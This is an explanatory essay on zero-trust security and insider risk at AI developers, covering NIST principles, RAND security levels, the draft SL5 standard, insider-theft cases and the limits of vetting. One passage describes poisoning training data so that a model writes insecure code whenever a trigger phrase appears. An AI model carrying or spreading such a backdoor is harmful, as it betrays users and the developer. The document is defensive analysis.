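# Zero-trust security in AI development: designing so that no individual has to be trusted

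## Zero trust, and what an AI developer has to protect

Zero trust is a way of designing computer systems so that no person, device or program gets access merely because it is inside the organisation. The system checks each request, wherever it comes from. Security engineers developed the idea for ordinary corporate and government networks. It has become urgent for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, because they hold files that cost a hundred million dollars or more to produce and that a thief can use immediately. Potential thieves include intelligence services able to bribe, deceive or impersonate an employee.

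### The guarded perimeter

The older design guards the boundary of a company's network and treats everyone inside as trusted. A firewall filters traffic between the network and the internet to keep strangers out, and staff log in at the office or through an encrypted connection from home. Anyone inside can then reach file servers, internal websites and databases with few further checks. Security engineers call this implicit trust, because access depends on being inside the network and nobody examines the individual request.

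A firewall cannot distinguish an employee from a stranger who has the employee's password. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that once attackers are through the perimeter, nothing hinders their movement from one system to the next. This is called lateral movement, and it lets an attacker who starts with one stolen password steal much more.

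A design in which one password opens everything scales badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 accounts and attackers have a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing any given password in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that they steal at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. Training that halves the risk per account lowers this only to 92 per cent, so a company of this size with this design should plan on an intruder being inside.

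The network's edge has also become hard to find. A company may now have several internal networks, remote offices, staff phones and rented cloud services, and Rose and colleagues point out that no single boundary encloses all of them.

### How the alternative arose

The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised the problem in 2004 under the ungainly name of de-perimeterisation. Its members argued against relying on a single fixed defence around a large network and against trusting a machine because of where it is plugged in. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave the approach its present name in reports of 2010. (Stephen Marsh had used the words "zero trust" in a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling in 1994, but his subject was a mathematical treatment of trust.)

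Google is the best-known early case. In 2009, attackers based in China broke into the company in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google responded by building BeyondCorp, an internal system that gives the office network no privileges. Employees reach internal applications through the same gateway, with the same checks on user and device, whether they are at headquarters or at home. Google described the migration in a series of articles between 2014 and 2018, which made it plausible that a very large firm could work this way.

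NIST published its zero-trust guideline, SP 800-207, in August 2020, and a presidential order in May 2021 directed US federal agencies to adopt the approach. For a later practice guide, NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 example systems from commercial products. The variety of these systems shows that zero trust is a set of principles rather than a single product an organization can buy.

Rose and colleagues set the principles out as seven tenets. In plain words:

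1. Everything that stores data or computes counts as a resource to protect. That includes rented software and, where they can reach company systems, employees' own laptops.
2. The company secures all communication, on its own network as much as on anyone else's. A request from inside the building has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The company grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs. Getting into one system opens no other.
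4. The rules for access take account of circumstances, such as who is asking, the state of their device, the time of day and any departure from their usual behaviour.
5. No device counts as sound merely because the company owns it. The company watches the condition of its machines and may turn away a laptop with a known flaw.
6. Checks come before access and continue after it. A user may have to prove their identity again partway through a session, for instance on asking for something new.
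7. The company gathers as much information as it can about its machines, its traffic and the requests it receives, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues concede that an organisation may not meet all of these ideals in pure form, and they expect most to combine zero trust with perimeter defence. Zero trust itself still has a boundary. They compare it to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted equally. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects, which shrinks the area of shared trust behind it.

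The guideline's checks establish only that a request is authentic and that the rules permit it, which is an important limit for AI developers. A bribed engineer who uses the proper laptop to request a file the job requires passes all of these checks. The third tenet restricts what that engineer can take, but a design that relies on no individual also needs measures beyond verifying identity.

### What there is to steal or spoil

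An AI developer's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and later models have cost more. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights may reveal) and some computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

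Such a loss is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copy. The thief can use it without the monitoring and restrictions the developer imposes on customers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Two features of model weights make them easier to protect. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Staff use the weights constantly, but very few tasks require anyone to read the whole file.

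Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better, have neither advantage. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of these insights from the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year from better methods alone. A rival who learns the methods gets that gain without doing the research. Yet an insight may be in source code, a design document, a chat message and the heads of several dozen people at once, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey one. Encrypting a server does not stop someone who knows an insight from revealing it in conversation.

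The same report treats protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights, since a stolen model can reveal some of the methods behind it. A developer might still aim for stronger security for its weights than for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

Source code contains many of the insights and also controls the developer's systems, so a developer has to worry about both theft and alteration. For training data, alteration is the greater worry. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and competitors can often do the same, so they have less reason to steal it. But an intruder who can edit the data can poison it by adding examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Altered weights or training code could have the same effect, and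 the developer would then distribute the compromised model under its own name.

RAND's 2024 report left this kind of tampering outside its scope. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by the report's lead author, Nevo, calls for a national programme against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The wider aim is right for a company whose staff can change what a model learns, because a design that only stops files from leaving would miss an insider who tampers with a model without taking anything out.

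### The places where these assets sit

A model passes through half a dozen kinds of machine before it reaches the public. A researcher writes code on a laptop and sends it to the code repository, which also holds colleagues' work and a record of past changes. The job then goes to a training cluster, thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, to a storage system so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A long training run can leave many checkpoints, which researchers load to test the model, train it further on narrower material or study its inner workings. When the model is ready, staff copy the weights to inference servers, the machines that answer users' queries, which may be in several data centres.

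The developer often does not own the data centres it uses, and may not own the chips. Cloud companies and data-centre operators then supply their own administrators, technicians and guards, some of whom have physical access to the hardware. An insider is anyone with authorised access, so these people are insiders just as the developer's researchers are.

RAND named five environments that need protection, distinguished by use: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use of its models, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. The last puts a copy of the weights on machines that someone else runs.

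In a perimeter design, someone who steals one researcher's password can follow the path a model takes during development, from the laptop to the repository, the cluster and then the checkpoint store, because each system accepts anyone coming from the previous one. Under zero trust, each step is a separate request, and the thief has to pass a new check each time.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

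How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking and how. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which someone could reach and copy weights, and sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less protected copy
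- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and leaked electronic emissions
- unauthorised physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job candidates

The access checks that NIST describes most directly address stolen credentials and attackers' movement between systems. They do much less against wiretaps, and even less against extortion of someone who already has access.

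RAND then defines five classes of attacker by resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and a matching security level for each. A system at a given level can likely thwart the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority work |
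| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The strongest states, on the few targets they want most |

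The scale first requires protection against insiders at SL3. A company can therefore meet the SL2 benchmark and follow industry best practice throughout without any protection against its own staff, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND also includes zero trust in its requirements, using a four-stage maturity model published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It asks for the lowest stage ("Traditional") at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3 and the highest ("Optimal") at SL4. Each is one item in a longer list of controls.

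The feasibility estimates behind the levels are expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to rate each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND gives an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, and a top state more than 80 per cent. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed more about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and the strongest states. The scores for those states may well be too low, since several national security experts reported that the great majority of the top-tier operations they knew of had never become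 public. RAND offers its benchmarks as guidance and does not intend them as a compliance standard.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 and led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, is writing a standard for the top level, SL5. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which it labelled a preliminary draft. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it states only what SL5 would add or change. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing that a company must plan years ahead if it wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

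The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It aims to protect model weights, research and software, as well as inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could use to imitate a model. The online edition, revised on 4 June, is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls in ten families. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the draft states that being listed does not mean endorsement.

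## Why no individual is trusted by default, tested on known insider cases

"Zero trust" covers two ideas. The narrow idea, set out in NIST's guideline, is that a company should not trust a request just because of where on the network it comes from. The wider idea is that a single dishonest person or compromised account should not be enough to lose the model weights. An AI developer needs the wider idea too, because a company can adopt the narrow one in full and still lose everything that one of its engineers has permission to open.

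Rose and colleagues acknowledge in the guideline's discussion of threats that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account has permission to reach. In their example, a thief with a human resources employee's login and company laptop can open the employee database as easily as the employee can. The checks keep the thief out of other systems, and software that compares each request with the account's usual behaviour may detect unusual activity sooner than a firewall would. Rose and colleagues also note that once being on the network no longer gives attackers access, they have to take over an existing account or device, so the accounts with access to the most valuable resources become their main targets. At an AI developer, many of those accounts belong to the researchers who train the models and the engineers who run the clusters.

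### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google, the company best known for narrow zero trust, as a software engineer in 2019, a year after it published the last of its BeyondCorp articles. In its indictment of February 2025, the US Department of Justice alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material concerned Google's specialised AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

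Prosecutors described Ding's method in their first indictment, in March 2024. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Ding was an authorised employee using an authorised laptop on the company's network, so he passed identity and device checks. Encrypting the files in storage would not have stopped him either, because he had permission to read them.

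Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting a company he had founded there, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google could not tell from the badge records where Ding himself was. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google became alarmed only after he uploaded more files in December 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, more than a year and a half after the first upload.

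Controls on outgoing data were the most relevant to this theft, because the engineer uploaded every stolen page to a personal account. The account was on one of Google's own products, which may have made the uploads harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Tighter limits on read access might have reduced how much was stolen, though the engineer legitimately needed at least some of the files to work on this infrastructure.

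A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* contrasts the prison term with a standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

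A sentence of under a year seems unlikely to deter someone who expects to found a company on the stolen material. This is a reason to prevent such copying rather than rely on punishing it afterwards.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. The job gave him broad access to the company's confidential information. xAI sued him in August 2025. It alleges that on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million for his shares, he copied documents from his work laptop to at least one personal system. It says he resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

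*xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them and deleted his browser history and system logs. When he left, he signed a statement that he had returned company property and deleted any copies. xAI says that statement was false. It also claims that he admitted the copying, both in handwriting and aloud.

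If these allegations are true, the signed statement was the weakest control in the case, because Li was vouching for himself. A company can cut off a departing employee's access quickly only if it knows the employee is leaving, and xAI says that Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned. Controls that do not depend on knowing this, such as a block on file transfers from work laptops to personal systems, would have applied on 25 July. Li had broad access because the team was small. In a group of 20, almost everyone may need almost everything, so dividing information by task achieves less than it would in a staff of thousands.

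xAI also brought a separate suit against OpenAI, and US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026. She held that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI may not file an amended version. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct. It did not decide the suit against Li, and the account of what he copied remains xAI's allegation.

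### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The third case is still before the courts. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, hid a recorder in one of its San Francisco conference rooms on 28 September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison.

Someone wrapped a thumb-sized recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television in a room that OpenAI reserves for executives and their assistants. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* identifies the hardware as an inexpensive hobbyist circuit board with a microphone. Prosecutors say that Alfozan searched for information about meeting rooms and executives' calendars, and that he used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to record continuously and encrypt the memory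 card. They also say he modified the device so that no data passed between it and the television, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

OpenAI's staff found the recorder two days later during a security sweep. Cameras filmed Alfozan returning to the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. The same day, the security team opened a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder, MyJoyOnline reported in *Saudi man charged with planting 'sophisticated' recording device in OpenAI office*. The Justice Department arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

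None of NIST's seven tenets covers a microphone. The recorder made no requests to company systems, so there was nothing to check, and neither encrypted storage nor a limit on outgoing network traffic would have affected it. Physical measures, namely the sweep, the cameras and the bag search, caught it, but the restriction on who could use the room evidently did not keep it out.

At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. If that is right, many meetings had already been recorded before the sweep, which makes the quick discovery less reassuring.

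His motive is in dispute. Prosecutors cite frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In October they left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, as The Straits Times reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. By November prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. The next day the government asked to have him returned to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

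### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). A prosecutor later told the court that his computer held trade-secret material but did not say publicly what it was. An engineer's computer might hold such material for legitimate reasons.

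None of the three cases is a proven theft of weights, and no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed model is publicly known. The nearest examples are the leaks RAND counted, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already chosen to share the weights with people outside the company. Meta had given its weights to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

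The lack of a public case of an insider stealing model weights is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, since the original stays where it was, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Without public cases, nobody can calculate how often insiders steal weights, so the argument for guarding against them has to rest on reasoning from similar kinds of theft.

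### The argument for the wider idea

The reasoning runs from four premises to a conclusion:

1. A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights.
2. Among thousands of people with access, over several years, someone will turn malicious, give in to a threat, fall for a trick or lose control of an account.
3. The company cannot reliably identify that person beforehand.
4. Outside attackers work through insiders' accounts, so an honest employee's account can do the same damage as a dishonest employee.

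Therefore the company should arrange its systems so that no single person or account can cause the loss. This conclusion also depends on the judgement that the expected harm from theft exceeds the delay and expense of the safeguards.

It is hard to dispute that the loss is permanent, though a stolen model's commercial value fades. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that pace continues, a rival could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing power it originally took. The danger of misuse fades more slowly, because the stolen copy stays as capable as it was.

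The claim that someone will fail depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose 2,000 people have accounts that could copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^2000, or 33 per cent, in a year and 86 per cent over five years. If the individual risk is ten times smaller, the figures are 4 per cent and 18 per cent. The argument still holds at these lower figures when the loss is permanent and very large, but it is much less pressing for a company that gives only 20 people this access.

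Independence is also a generous assumption, because an intelligence service can approach one employee after another until somebody agrees. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* concerns two Twitter employees accused of passing users' private information to Saudi Arabia. Twitter had fewer than 4,000 employees at the time. A jury convicted one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an agent of a foreign government, money laundering and other counts, and acquitted him of five counts of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him. One notorious case can't establish a general rate, but it shows that a state can find more than one willing person in a workforce of that size.

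People with access can fail in quite different ways:

- A malicious insider acts for personal gain, out of resentment or on behalf of someone else. Some take the job honestly and change later, while others take it in order to steal.
- A coerced insider acts under threat, perhaps against relatives abroad. Safeguards that stop one person acting alone protect this employee as well, since a threat achieves little if the victim cannot deliver.
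- A deceived insider believes that the request is legitimate. The intern with Ding's badge may have been one.
- A careless insider leaves a password in shared code or a laptop in a taxi.
- An impersonated employee has done nothing at all. An outsider is using the account.

A system that checks identity and permission may receive the same request whether the insider is malicious, bribed, deceived or careless. Training helps against deception and carelessness, but not bribery. Background checks are aimed mainly at malice. Limits on what any one account can do apply in all four cases, which is a large part of why they are appealing.

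Background checks identify some of these people in advance, but Ding's timeline suggests how much can develop after hiring. Prosecutors place his talks with a Chinese company in about June 2022, roughly three years after Google hired him and a few weeks after the uploads began. Even after an 11-day trial, Chhabria ruled that the evidence was insufficient to prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. A security team can act on suspicion, without proof beyond reasonable doubt, but in 2022 it would have had far less evidence than the jury had in 2026.

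There is plenty of evidence that outsiders use insiders' accounts, and Twitter is again a clear example. In July 2020 a 17-year-old and his accomplices phoned employees, posed as the company's IT help desk and persuaded some of them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. They used the passwords to reach internal tools and take over accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Elon Musk, according to the New York Department of Financial Services' *Twitter Investigation Report* (2020). Narrow zero trust solves part of this problem. Also requiring a physical security key at login would have defeated the fake page, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken control of an employee's laptop and waited for the employee to log in.

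This makes the argument strong for weights, even at a company whose staff are all honest. The argument is weaker for algorithmic insights, because anyone who understands them can pass them on in conversation. The company can limit how many people know each insight and how much each person knows, but it will still depend on the honesty of those who know.

### Speed, morale and the need to trust someone

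Safeguards of this kind slow research. Researchers move quickly because they can read a colleague's code, load a checkpoint and try an idea the same afternoon, and a day's delay at each step would put a company behind its rivals. However, the disruption varies greatly between assets. Few tasks require anyone to copy the full weights, so strict control over copying interrupts little work. Restricting source code interrupts far more, and the lost time is a serious objection there.

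The other worry is that people who feel distrusted may work less willingly or leave. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found some experimental support for this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, one player decided how much effort to make for another, who could impose a minimum beforehand. Most players made less effort when the other imposed a minimum, and many of them said they took it as a sign of distrust. The game involved strangers and small stakes, and the players were reacting to a partner's choice to control them personally. A rule that binds everyone, including the chief executive, is less of a sign of distrust. It can also protect people from suspicion, because after a leak the company can rule out those who had no means of causing it.

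A deeper objection is that somebody must be trusted in the end. If a guard watches the engineers, someone has to watch the guard. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic technical version of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He showed how a programmer could alter a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer runs, so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would spot this change, so in Thompson's scheme the altered compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. The programmer could then restore the clean source code. After that, nobody could find the flaw by reading the source of either program, yet every new copy of the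 compiler would contain it.

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. No company can write all its own software, let alone make its own chips, so on this view a design that relies on no one is impossible.

That is correct if zero trust means trusting nobody at all. In the wider sense, it means trusting nobody alone, and later work on Thompson's own example shows how that can work. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a test for the altered compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit.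 A mismatch is a reason to investigate. To escape the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

The tester still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't have the same flaw, but an attacker now has to compromise both compilers. Dividing a sensitive decision between people helps for the same reason, but only to the extent that they are independent. Two engineers who report to the same manager may both give in to a single instruction from that manager.

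### The chief executive and the chief security administrator

A chief executive rarely has a reason to access the model weights, so a company loases almost nothing by withholding that access. The chief executive's authority is harder to limit, because an executive who cannot copy a file can order a subordinate to copy it and dismiss one who refuses. The design therefore has to let staff refuse such an order safely and prevent the chief executive from changing the rules alone.

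A rule that no executive can authorise a release of the weights alone protects against impersonators as well as corrupt executives. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Staff who know the rule have a reason to refuse such a request even if the imitation convinces them.

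The chief security administrator has less formal authority but far more technical power. Under zero trust, a central service grants or denies each request, and whoever configures that service can grant themselves access. Rose and colleagues list this among the threats to their design and recommend that companies log and audit every configuration change. This remedy fails if the same administrator can edit the logs, so a company has to send them to a system the administrator cannot alter. It also has to require a second person's approval before a change takes effect.

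A chief executive and a security chief acting together could defeat most internal safeguards, since one can fire people who object and the other can rewrite the rules. Preventing this requires giving part of the power to approve a release to people whose jobs neither of them controls, such as a board committee or an outside company.

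## What vetting can and cannot establish

Vetting means investigating a person before an employer gives them a sensitive job, and usually again at intervals afterwards. The investigator tries to judge whether the person is likely to steal, give in to pressure or be careless with secrets. Vetting seems to contradict zero trust, since it looks like a way of deciding whom to trust.

Vetting is compatible with zero-trust security as long as passing it gives nobody access. Passing makes a person eligible for a position, and the company's systems then check that person's requests like anyone else's. Vetting lowers the chance that someone with access is hostile, and technical limits reduce the damage if the vetting was wrong. The US government already separates eligibility from access. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) explains that people may see classified information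 only if an agency has found them eligible, granted the clearance and confirmed that they need to know that particular information.

### The five levels in the draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public vetting scheme for AI developers is in the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, assigned to positions rather than people. A company would set each position's level according to its access to the protected models and to critical security systems, and would review it every year. Outside developers who work on those systems would also have levels. The full definitions are in a separate framework document.

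| Level | Position and screening | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access; disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form; interviews with the employee and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the rules on two-person authorisation |
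| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights; form and interviews; rescreening every 13 months | Also follows special custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the questionnaire on which applicants for US security clearances list their past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The private version would ask for similar information, but the company could check the answers only against sources it can lawfully access. Lying on the government form is also a federal crime, and a company cannot give its own form the same legal force.

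Rescreening gives the company another chance to notice someone who has changed since joining. If a theft lasts 12 months, about as long as Linwei Ding's uploads at Google, and starts at a random point in the cycle, screening every 18 months has a two-in-three chance of falling within that period, and screening every 13 months has about a 92 per cent chance. The screeners would still have to notice something. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

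Some of the duties may be hard to enforce. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, voids nearly all contracts that stop a former employee from joining a competitor. A developer there could probably hold a former weight custodian to a promise to keep secrets, but not to a promise to stay out of the industry.

Thorough vetting takes time, which is a problem when a company wants new researchers to start work. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards. US agencies can similarly grant an interim clearance after an initial review of the questionnaire and some database checks.

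### What a private employer cannot see

Walsh and colleagues divide the US government's vetting process into as many as six steps. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, where necessary, sponsors the applicant for a clearance. The applicant fills in the questionnaire and may give fingerprints. After the initial screening, an investigator collects records, contacts references and may interview the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the file against national guidelines and decides whether the person is eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a medical or psychological examination. Those who pass enter continuous vetting.

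Clearances come in three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The government also divides some of the most sensitive material into compartments, and a Top Secret holder needs separate approval for each.

Continuous vetting is fairly new. Until recently, someone with a clearance went through a new investigation only every five to ten years, so a spy who had just passed one could expect years before the next. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in 2015 the Defense Department tried automated checks on about 100,000 cleared people, searching government and commercial databases for signs of crime or irregular finances. All federal employees, contractors and members of the armed services are now enrolled in such a system. It covers terrorism, foreign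 travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to an agency. People also fill in an updated questionnaire every five years.

A private employer can search court and other public records and, within limits, buy a credit report. It cannot see the government's border records, its files on terrorism suspects or the confidential reports that banks file on suspicious transactions. It also cannot ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's name has come up in intercepted messages. These sources are the most likely to reveal someone who works for a foreign state but has a clean record.

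The law also limits how a company may vet people. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. California bars employers from asking about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is pending, and from demanding applicants' social-media passwords. Federal disability law restricts medical questions before a job offer. These rules protect ordinary workers from intrusive employers, and legislators mostly wrote them without considering people entrusted with AI models.

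A California law requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and give the candidate the right to a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage, that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An investigator who suspects that a candidate works for a foreign intelligence service does not want the candidate to read the file, but reading it may be the only way for an innocent candidate to correct a mistake.

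Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and may be inadequate against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised text of the screening control that is apparently part of the standard's June 2026 update, describes two possible paths. The first is a formal partnership in which government investigators and adjudicators do the vetting under their existing powers. This would give the strongest assurance, but it needs the government's participation and perhaps a new law. The second is the SenL scheme, which a company can use by itself. The Task Force describes vetting at the highest levels as an area of active research, so neither path is a finished procedure.

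### Why most people who fail a screening test are innocent

Even with unlimited access to records, a vetting test that is usually right about each person would flag far more innocent people than spies, because spies are rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of employees are spies, that the test flags a fraction *s* of the spies, and that it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. Flagged spies are then *sp* of the workforce and flagged innocents are *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that a flagged person is a spy is

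*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is tiny too. An examiner can usually lower *f* only by making the test more lenient, which lets more spies pass.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test slightly more accurate than the median in the studies it reviewed. Examiners can set a strict threshold to catch most of the spies or a lenient one to spare most of the innocent.

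| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict threshold, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. The lenient threshold raises this to one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. It acknowledged that the test might deter some people or prompt confessions, which it can do without being accurate if people believe it works.

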